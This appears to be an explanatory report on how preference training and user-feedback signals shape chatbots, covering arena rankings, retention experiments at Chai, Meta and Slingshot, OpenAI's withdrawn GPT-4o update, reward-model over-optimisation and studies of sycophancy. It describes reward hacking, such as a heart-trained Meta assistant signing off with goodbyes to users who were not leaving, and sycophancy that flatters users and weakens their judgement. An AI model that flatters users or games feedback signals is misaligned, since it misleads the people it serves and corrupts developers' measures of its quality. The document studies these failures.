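Arena votes do not record how strongly people feel, so a ranking could not have shown how much GPT-4o meant to these users. Their protest is good evidence that greater capability does not always make up for losing a manner that users like. But it is poor evidence about preference data, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed in nearly every way and people often resent the replacement of a product they are used to. Users can also be attached to a chatbot that does not serve them well. A few months before the protest, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users.

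OpenAI now treats ChatGPT's manner as something to fix in its own right. In its notes on GPT-5.3 Instant, released in 2026, the company wrote that problems of tone, relevance and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks" but determine whether ChatGPT feels helpful or frustrating. The notes include no measurements, and only retention experiments could show whether fixing these problems brings people back.

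### How closely do votes and benchmarks agree?

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of the same models agree. It is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) ranks chatbots on multi-turn conversations in European languages and compares the result with other rankings. Agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.60 with the arena, 0.40 with GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), 0.20 with Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and 0.00 with BrowseComp (finding facts on the web). This order is consistent with conversation drawing on something that knowledge tests miss. But the comparison covers only five models, which form ten pairs, and the arena ranking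 agreed on eight of them, just one more than GPQA Diamond.

Automated tests of chat do not follow the arena closely either. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), a language model judged chatbots' answers, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.48 with arena scores. The judge's rankings agreed with each other far better, at about 0.90, so the judge was consistent but did not reliably choose what arena voters choose. Lambert reports that when developers trained towards such a judge, one model with 7 billion parameters appeared to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval in April 2024, but models of this kind did not perform as well in general use and few people adopted them.

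Arena rankings can agree much more closely with benchmark scores when the benchmark tests what voters are asking for. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a separate arena for Basque. Its rankings had a correlation above 0.80 with average scores on Basque benchmarks, and the correlation was particularly strong for tests written in Basque rather than translated from English. The rankings had no correlation on average with Spanish benchmarks and a strongly negative correlation with some Spanish and English tests, because models that had become better at Basque had become worse at those languages. A low correlation may therefore reflect only a poor choice of benchmark.

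Benchmark scores can correlate highly with human votes across many models and still miss the effect of preference training entirely. When the models range from very weak to very strong, the strong ones will tend to win votes and score well on tests, whatever their manner. The effect of preference training is the difference between two versions of one model, which a correlation across many models doesn't measure.

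Tests of reward models have the same problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared reward models' scores on RewardBench, the first benchmark for such models, with the results when developers used the models in training. Among the best reward models, higher scores went with worse results.

### Is a better-liked answer a better answer?

Critics have long dismissed RLHF as "just style transfer". Lambert replies that style is a large part of what people value in any writing and cannot be cleanly separated from information. Popular retellings such as *Sapiens* reach millions of readers with material that was already in print. He argues that if RLHF only made chatbots more fun, that would still be "delivered value".

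One of Lambert's examples is a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt answer tells her to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one says that her reaction is normal, then suggests doing one practice run now, choosing the one or two points that people should remember, and resting. Most people would probably prefer the warmer answer, but it also gives better advice, since it tells her what to do first and what to leave out. That supports Lambert's view that manner and substance go together. It also means that a vote for the warmer answer would not show whether the voter preferred its manner or its substance.

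Lambert's other comparison gives the answers of two versions of Tülu 3, one from before preference training and one from after, to the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The earlier version wrote four plain paragraphs, while the later one wrote a longer answer with headings, bold type and numbered lists. Lambert judges the information to be similar, and both answers open with a usable definition. A student might find the longer answer easier to revise from, or might only find it more impressive. Lambert notes that long answers can feel more thorough and trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. A researcher could test this by giving each answer to different readers and checking what they had understood, but none of the comparisons described above did so.

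How much the objection matters depends on what the user wants. If she wants company or a funny poem, much of the benefit comes from enjoying the answer, so her preference is close to a direct measure of its value. If she wants to understand a tax rule or fix a program, the benefit depends mainly on whether the answer works, and her preference is only a guess about that.

InstructGPT shows how such guesses can go wrong. When it was asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer began with a disclaimer that there was no way to predict this accurately, and only later included the possibility that the pumpkin would be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this hedging came from their instructions to annotators, which told them to reward humility about what one knows. GPT-3's answer was that a pumpkin is a strong magnet, so an annotator would have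 been right to prefer InstructGPT's. But a chatbot trained on that choice would still have learned to hedge on questions like this one.

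## Does learning from users' reactions keep them coming back?

Learning from users' reactions kept more of them coming back in at least one companion app. Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. In 2023 it reported that using past reactions to choose the chatbot's replies raised the share of new users active on their thirtieth day by about 30%. Nobody has published a comparable result for a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Meta's training got its assistant more heart reactions from users, but Meta did not report whether more users came back.

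### Thirty days on Chai

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started from a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, that had been further trained on novels. They used Chai's logs to see whether users kept chatting after a reply and whether they pressed the button to get a new one, rather than asking annotators to compare replies. They then trained small reward models, with 124 million parameters, to predict these two signals. For each user message, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

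The chatbot itself never changed, and the reward model could only pick among replies the chatbot would have written anyway, which limits how far the reward model could push any one habit.

Chai gave new users either the plain chatbot or one of three versions with a reward model, and followed groups of at least 10,000 people for thirty days. The table shows changes relative to the plain chatbot.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Retention on day 30 |
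|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% ± 4.4 |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% ± 4.5 |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% ± 4.5 |

Chai did not publish the underlying retention rates. If 10 in 100 users of the plain chatbot were still active on day 30, a 30.3% gain would raise that to about 13.

The reward model that lengthened conversations most improved retention least, while the one that hardly lengthened them improved it twice as much. If the margins are standard errors, that difference in retention is hard to attribute to chance, but the difference between 24.7% and 30.3% could be chance. Predicting continuation as well as retries may therefore have done no more for retention than predicting retries alone.

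Irvine and colleagues do not explain the difference. Requests for a new reply fell by about the same amount in all three groups, so the number of retries can't account for it. Perhaps a question or a cliffhanger gets people to answer right away without giving them a reason to return next month, while a retry marks a reply bad enough to spoil the experience. Avoiding bad replies also seems to have mattered more than finding the very best ones when Chai used star ratings, although Chai tested the ratings only against conversation length. About 84% of ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error, while one that predicted three or more lengthened them by 9.8%.

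The gain in retention grew over the thirty days in all three groups. If users had simply enjoyed a change, the gain would probably have shrunk.

According to the paper's abstract, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%, "which translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%. These figures cannot describe the same system. The version that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. The largest increase in length among the paper's results is 54%, for a reward model combined with Pygmalion, a differently trained version of GPT-J. The text still has an "X" in several places where a number should be, so the 70% may come from a test that was left out of the paper.

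### Why conversation length misleads

Developers like to measure conversation length because it gives results quickly. Chai's usual length test ran for twelve hours, while its retention test ran for thirty days, and most of its experiments measured only length. For example, Irvine and colleagues found that ten times more training data for the reward model added 11.4 percentage points to the gain in length, and ten times more parameters added 5.0. They did not test whether either change brought more people back.

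Conversation length is also hard to average. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's 531,044 conversations had ten messages or fewer, while one in a thousand had more than 5,000. A few enormous conversations dominate the average and keep it from stabilizing, so Chai excluded every conversation of more than 100 messages. As a result, a better reply that extended a conversation from 80 messages to 150 would remove that conversation from the average.

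Conversation length also depends on things other than what the replies say. Chai limited users who didn't pay to 70 messages a day, which ended some conversations. Conversations also became 3% shorter when Chai delayed each reply by one second, and 6% shorter when it delayed each reply by two.

In customer support, a short conversation is usually a success. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026)

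 describes an eight-day test in which a company gave random groups of customers either its old support bot or a new agent trained by reinforcement learning. As *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* reports, conversations with the new agent had 48% fewer messages, and the share of customers who contacted the company again within five days fell from 42.7% to 39.8%. The company counted both as improvements, though customers' average satisfaction rating was slightly lower. On Chai, the same changes in length and return would have meant failure.

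A general assistant falls between the two. Some users need only one quick answer, while someone writing a novel with the chatbot's help has good reason to come back. A single retention figure combines both kinds of user.

### More hearts for Meta's assistant

Meta went further than Chai and changed the chatbot itself. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes work on Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Users can hold down a reply to add a heart, but they do so for only about 0.1% of replies.

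The team first looked for signals that correlated with users staying. They compared new users by the share of first-day replies they had marked with a heart, and checked who was active between days 8 and 14. After adjusting for factors such as how many prompts people had written, they found that a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of being active. The same increase for thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. If 30% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to 31.6%.

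This correlation does not show that earning a heart brings anyone back, because people who already like a chatbot are more likely both to leave hearts and to return. Ten percentage points is also 100 times the average rate of 0.1%. The most successful model in Meta's later experiment raised the rate to 0.128%, which would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02% if the regression were taken literally. The real effect could be larger if hearts also reflect a better experience among the many users who never leave one, but Han and colleagues did not test this.

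They next trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the first higher 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none trained to earn hearts, the average score of their replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tried the versions on users. Meta could therefore estimate before a release whether hearts would rise or fall. The team warns that retention is much harder to predict this way. It also found the reward model poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

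A heart reaction ought to be less informative than an annotator's choice, because the user has no second reply to compare. To see how much this matters, the team took an Anthropic set of comparisons and kept only one answer from each pair, labelled good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at predicting choices than one trained on the pairs. But the labels came from deliberate comparisons, so the test doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses when its labels depend on users' moods and habits.

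For the main experiment, Meta trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three learned from a helpfulness reward model, trained on annotators' comparisons, and from a safety reward model. They differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts. Meta assigned users to the versions at random and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in tests | Replies containing "bye" |
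|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 (+9.7%) | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 (+28%) | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is convincing, but the smaller gain is less certain. Its 95% interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%, and is probably too narrow. Meta assigned users to the versions but calculated the interval as if every prompt were independent, even though someone who leaves one heart is likely to leave more.

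Han and colleagues write that hearts rose "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but their figures show losses on both. They report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the version with the lower weight and 16% in the other. These percentages mean little, because only differences between rewards matter. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the larger drop, from 1.53 to 1.28, means that annotators would prefer the version without hearts about 56% of the time. For the smaller drop, the figure is 52%. Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both versions.

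The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, but the length of its replies hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. With the higher weight, training also produced a clear case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what its developers wanted. Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. The chatbot began to sign off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" when users weren't leaving. It told one user who had just said hello that it had been nice chatting, and it answered another's gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

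These habits might have driven people away, or the warmer tone might have brought them back. The published A/B results cover hearts but not retention, which Han and colleagues leave to future work.

### Companion characters and annotators' choices

Meta measured something close to retention for the companion characters that Nie and colleagues describe. The main reward used to train them came from annotators' comparisons. The table gives week-long A/B results for the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch, each tested against the version before it. "Days active" is the average share of days on which a user took part, and "amount of use" counts only people who took part. The second column shows how often a reward model rated the new version's replies to users' prompts as better. I have rounded the margins.

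| Version | Reward model's preference for it | Days active | Amount of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 52.2% | −0.4% ± 1.3 | +3.5% ± 4.4 |
| V9 | 53.6% | +1.7% ± 1.0 | +1.4% ± 4.5 |
| V10 | 63.7% | +2.1% ± 1.2 | +3.8% ± 3.5 |
| V11 | 66.5% | +4.5% ± 1.0 | +18.2% ± 2.5 |
| V12 | 70.7% | +0.1% ± 0.4 | −2.9% ± 2.7 |
| V13 | 58.8% | +2.1% ± 0.6 | +19.4% ± 2.3 |
| V14 | 68.1% | +8.8% ± 2.4 | +11.2% ± 3.9 |
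| V15 | 55.7% | +0.4% ± 0.5 | +5.0% ± 1.0 |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions gained on both measures, but their figures show that six did. Four of those six gained by more than the margin of error on both.

Each release changed several things at once, so preference training cannot account for all of the gains. V9 let users ask for pictures, and V10 let the chatbot decide when to send them. The team attributes V9's whole gain in days active to pictures, and says they were the main reason for V10's gain.

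Two narrower tests are more informative. In one, Meta trained the same starting model twice with reinforcement learning, once using prompts from conversations with the latest version and once using prompts from older versions. The recent prompts led to 1.6% more days active and 10.6% more use. In the other, changing only the training algorithm raised days active by 1.5%. How a developer does preference training can therefore affect how often people return. But neither test included a model without preference training, so neither measures the total value of the annotators' choices.

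Most benchmark scores changed little while people's use of the characters changed a great deal. From V10 to V14, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed between 84.1 and 85.2. The main exception was MBPP, a coding test, where the score fell from 69.0 to 55.8. Over the same releases, use rose by 18%, fell by 3%, then rose by 19% and again by 11%. This is some of the best public evidence that benchmarks can miss changes that matter to users, but it does not isolate the cause.

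Small differences in preference may also matter. Before the launch, annotators preferred V2 to V1 only 51.3% of the time, equivalent to about nine points on the arena's scale. In a small A/B test, V2 still raised use by 3.2%, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. The next two versions won 50.4% and 50.2% of comparisons and raised use by 2.6% and 2.1%, the second well within its margin of error. Three small tests are too few to show how votes and use are related.

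V12 is an example of over-optimisation. The reward model strongly preferred its replies to users' prompts, yet people used it less. On prompts from Meta's internal testers, the reward model preferred V12's replies only 43.7% of the time. Meta then decided to keep the preference rate below 65%. Nie and colleagues say that later versions stayed below that limit, but V14's rate was 68.1%, and it had the largest gain in days active of any version. A wide gap between the preference rates on the two sets of prompts looks like a better warning of over-optimisation than a high rate on one set.

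The team also explains why it kept user signals out of reinforcement learning. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and rarely give one when the chatbot asks early on what they need. A model trained to earn thumbs-up would learn to flatter and to answer at length before it understood the request. The assistant that kept saying goodbye had been trained on heart reactions, which had much the same bias. Chai's method was less exposed to this problem because it only chose among four replies.

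### How large are the gains?

A developer who tries several versions and keeps the one with the best result will usually overestimate the gain, because luck probably contributed to that result. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) corrected for it in *SAGE* when they improved Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI.

They did not train the model. In each of eight cycles, AI agents studied recent conversations and proposed new instructions for it, clinicians reviewed them, and an A/B test of about 48 hours measured how many users returned the next day. Multiplying the winners' measured gains together gives a rise of 29.4%. To remove the luck, the team replaced each measured gain $y$ with

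$$\hat{\theta} = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(y - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average effect of all the candidates, $\tau$ is the estimated spread of their true effects, and $s$ is the standard error of the measurement. The noisier the test, the closer the corrected gain comes to the average. In the last cycle the measured gain was 6.5%. With $\mu$ at 1.02%, $\tau$ at 1.88% and $s$ at 3.07%, the corrected gain is about 2.5%. Over all eight cycles the total falls to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. Meta's largest gains would shrink less, because its tests were much more precise relative to the effects.

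Only two of Ash's eight cycles gave a clear result on their own, so the case depends on adding up many small gains. Slingshot also kept no group on the original instructions, so nobody observed the total gain directly. Next-day retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the period, but Zhu and colleagues do not treat that as confirmation because the app was also changing in other ways.

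Instructions to be honest rather than agreeable produced one of the clearer gains in retention, so pleasing people is not the only way to bring them back. But retention was not a sufficient test on its own. One candidate with an acceptable retention result gave sycophantic replies 13.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the version in use, and a separate check ruled it out.

The age of a product also affects what counts as a large gain. *Bridging Passive and Active* (2026) describes a better way to suggest opening questions to a chatbot's users, which raised their active days by 0.04%. The paper calls this highly significant for a mature app with a massive user base. V14's gain of 8.8% was about 200 times as large, but Meta's characters had been public for less than seven months, and a new product usually has more room to improve.

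### What developers have not published

OpenAI has used ordinary users' choices on a much larger scale. In *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, the Wall Street Journal reporters Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report that the company trained GPT-4o on comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. People involved in the training said that early versions trained heavily on this data improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, although the finished model did very well with users. This fits the idea that preference data adds something that benchmarks miss. But the evidence comes from insiders' accounts, and OpenAI has not published retention figures that would test the idea.

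The Decoder reports that OpenAI came to treat daily and weekly return rates as key measures of ChatGPT's success. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, staff who worried about an overeager model lost the argument when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

No developer has published an experiment that would answer the question for assistants. A developer would need to train two copies of one assistant, identical except that only one learned from people's comparisons, randomly assign users to each, and count how many were still using it after one month and after six. The developer would also need to publish the actual retention rates, which Chai and Meta left out, with separate figures for people who came for company and people who came to get work done. No developer has published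 retention for several versions of a chatbot alongside their arena scores either, so outsiders cannot check whether the version that wins more votes also keeps more users.

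## When does pleasing users stop helping them?

Pleasing users stops helping them when they like an answer for reasons unrelated to whether it is right or useful. The reason researchers have studied most is that the answer agrees with the user. In experiments, people have rated chatbots higher for taking their side, even when this made them less willing to settle a quarrel. The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. Users seemed to like it in a trial, but OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the release started because it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

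### How a flattering update reached ChatGPT

OpenAI trains its updates with several reward signals, which score whether an answer is correct, safe, liked by users and so on. The weight on each signal shapes how the chatbot behaves. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that people leave in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

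This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and gave no comparison of the update with and without the new signal. Meta's experiment with heart reactions makes the explanation more believable. It did isolate a user signal, and the chatbot also developed behaviors that attracted reactions without helping anyone.

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, which are tests on stored prompts, and experienced staff talk to the model. A small number of users then try it in an A/B test, where the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between paired answers and patterns of use. The offline evaluations and A/B tests of the April update generally looked good. Some staff said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concern was its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations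 measured sycophancy.

OpenAI had good numbers from users and a vague complaint from experts. It went with the users, and later described this as "the wrong call". The numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had relied on users' approval both to train the model and to test it. If flattery earns more thumbs-up, a model trained on thumbs-up will flatter, and an A/B test that counts thumbs-up will show an improvement.

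The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight. In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it will not help with flattery they continue to enjoy.

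### How quality can fall while the score rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers push a chatbot increasingly hard towards a high reward. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, used them to improve a chatbot, and checked the results against the large model.

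The simplest way to apply a reward model is best-of-n, the method that Chai used with four replies: the system keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. As $n$ grew, the small model's score for the winning answer kept rising. True quality rose, reached a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true quality follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

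$d$ is the square root of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the drift from the starting chatbot. The constant $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how fast the improvement wears off. Quality peaks at $d = a/2b$. The table uses invented values, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$.

| Answers to choose from (about) | Drift $d$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
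| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

In this example, the best-scoring of 22,000 answers is no better than the best-scoring of six, although its score is much higher. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the real curve from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the brackets.

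Part of the shortfall is the winner's curse again, because the answer with the highest score is often one that the reward model has overrated. In the simple case that Gao and colleagues analyse, such errors slow the improvement but never reverse it. They attribute the fall in quality mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may give ever higher scores to longer answers, and the chatbot will end up writing answers that are far too long.

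In these experiments, the usual safeguard, a penalty for drift, had the same effect as stopping the training earlier. It did not raise the quality reached at a given amount of drift. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their settings. Training reward models on more comparisons did help, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing.

Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods of this kind, with GPT-4's judgments used as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length during training did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

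*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives how much further a developer can push optimisation with more data in an idealised case. The largest achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, and the drift $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ that a developer can safely allow grows as $\log M$. The paper tests the first result with 600 to 300,000 comparisons on prompts from a public arena dataset, again with a large reward model in place of people. The formula fitted closely, though a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest reward model. Both curves imply steeply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise it by only 9%.

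In all these experiments, the judge is right by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their curves leave out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they actually want. More data can help a reward model predict that a user will enjoy flattery, but it doesn't make the flattery good for her. To find out whether flattery is good for users, researchers have to study how it affects them.

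### What agreement does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version endorsed what the person had done, about as often as commercial chatbots do, and the other disapproved. On seven-point scales, people who got the endorsing version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. They also rated its answers about 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

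The effects on judgement were larger in two further experiments, where 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes taken from Reddit. Reddit users had judged the person whose place they took to be in the wrong. Warm replies did not sway people significantly more or less than machine-like ones, and telling people that a human had written the reply made no significant difference either.

Training a chatbot on these participants' ratings would have pushed it towards the replies that made them less willing to apologise. But because one version endorsed participants' behaviour and the other disapproved of it, the experiments cannot show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. An apology is also not always due, and nobody established who had been at fault in the live conversations.

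*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots over three weeks. The 1,364 participants either talked regularly with one of these chatbots about personal matters or had no such conversations. The researchers made the neutral chatbot by removing validating language from an ordinary chatbot's replies. Many of the topics were questionable plans, such as ending a friendship. At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, and the team had planned the measure only as exploratory. The two groups did not differ detectably in mood, time spent with other people or humility about their own opinions.

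In a separate experiment by the same team, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Preference data would not normally record these reasons.

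Sometimes users cannot judge how useful a chatbot is. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on machine-learning problems with a more sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot, and mostly failed to notice how sycophancy affected the answers. One participant did worse with the sycophantic version and blamed their own uninformed questions. Another had a mistaken theory about a fault, got the correct explanation from the less sycophantic chatbot, and then rated that chatbot as unreliable because it had disagreed. Participants did, however, report more alternative ideas and a greater sense of improvement with the less sycophantic version.

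People also seem to like agreement only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. With no special instructions, it sided with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on questions where a neutral model would do so 50% of the time. The table shows how three of the versions did on factual questions when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, and how satisfied people were after discussing public policy with each.

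| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | 3.76 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | 4.41 |
| Told to agree strongly | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |

The 200 participants rated the model lower when it was less agreeable than usual, but not higher when it was more agreeable. The instructions changed its tone as well as its opinions, so people may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the model's help. A language model graded the emails and found no significant difference in quality between versions of the model, so here the less popular version did not help people measurably more.

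These experiments mostly compare one chatbot with another. A user might still be better off with a sycophantic chatbot than with none, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included investing, estimating a tax bill and sharing money with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to decide alone, talk to an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or talk to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

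The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic: 62% of its arguments supported the user's leaning. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after using it than people who decided alone, by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the convergence but didn't reverse it. It also made the conversations seem less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that it made people less keen to use the same chatbot again.

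This result may be much more positive than Cheng and colleagues' findings because it concerns a different kind of decision. Someone estimating a tax bill can learn a missing fact from a chatbot even if it also flatters her. In a quarrel, the missing information is mostly the other person's side, which the chatbot hasn't heard. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention that person's point of view. Agreement probably does the most harm when a user wants a second opinion and the chatbot has only her account.

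### Selecting for retention without training on it

Developers could avoid training on users' reactions and still end up with a chatbot that pleases people at their expense. They change their products often, and a new model or a single new line in a system prompt can alter behaviour in ways that nobody intended. Suppose a company A/B tests every change and keeps only those that hold or raise retention. Some changes will happen to make the chatbot agree more readily, admit ignorance less often, or ask more questions after it has already answered. If these habits keep people chatting, the company will be more likely to keep the changes that cause them.

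However, each A/B test supplies at most one bit of information, the decision to keep or drop a change. A comparison between two answers also supplies at most one bit, but Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2. A/B testing has therefore probably played a minor part in shaping chatbots so far. It would matter more if companies began to generate and test changes automatically, as Slingshot partly did with Ash.

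Retention also rises when a chatbot becomes more helpful, so selecting for it doesn't have to harm users. Instructions to be honest improved retention on Ash, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants did not want more flattery than they already got. On this view, A/B tests will mostly reward developers for solving people's problems. The April update to GPT-4o is a reason for caution, because A/B tests favoured it and OpenAI soon judged it to be worse for users. But those tests were small, and OpenAI has not published how much each measure moved.

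A developer could separate the two explanations by checking when a chatbot agrees. A more helpful version should side more often with users who are right and less often with users who are wrong, while a more sycophantic one will side more often with both. This is easy to test on questions with known answers. For quarrels, Naveed and Fain used pairs of accounts describing the same conflict from opposite sides. The model without special instructions cleared both parties of blame in 25% of 1,591 conflicts, and the most sycophantic version did so in 63%. A company could run such a test on every candidate version before looking at how well it retains users.

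The company could also look at whether returning users bring a new problem or the same one, since a user with a new problem is more likely to have been helped with the last. It could ask a random sample of users some weeks later whether the advice worked, which would catch failures they could not have seen during the conversation. For code or calculations, it could check the result directly.

The most direct evidence would come from an experiment that varied accuracy and agreement separately and counted who returned. Cheng and colleagues only asked people whether they would return, and Ibrahim and colleagues paid participants to complete their sessions, so neither measured retention. If two versions of a chatbot were equally accurate and people returned more often to the one that agreed with them more, the difference would show how much agreement alone increases retention.

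## Can AI feedback replace human judgements?

AI feedback is preference labels or scores from a language model instead of a person, and for some kinds of training it works about as well as human judgement. In 2023 Google trained one set of models on human labels and another on AI labels, and people liked the two sets of models' answers about equally. Later experiments got better results by asking people to judge only the pairs that an AI judge had probably got wrong. AI companies still buy human comparisons, though these cost at least 100 times as much as AI labels, and according to Lambert, nobody has studied whether human data gives the companies finer control over their products.

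### What the labels cost

Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* puts the 2026 price of one human comparison at about $1, and sometimes more than $10. A label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than $0.01. At these prices, 100,000 labels would cost about $100,000 from people, and sometimes more than $1 million, but less than $1,000 from the model.

The total cost of human judgements is often even higher, because developers pay several people to judge each pair and then discard some of the results. Nvidia's HelpSteer3 collection has at least three judgements for each of its 40,476 pairs, which would cost between $121,000 and $1.2 million at these prices. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks, as small. Buyers should expect to discard more of the early batches, and he thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that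 no final model used.

The price gap between human and AI feedback seems to have widened. In the Google study *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated that it cost $0.67 for a person to compare two summaries and $0.06 for GPT-4 to do it twice, once in each order, a ratio of 11 to 1.

### Why more labels cure noise but not bias

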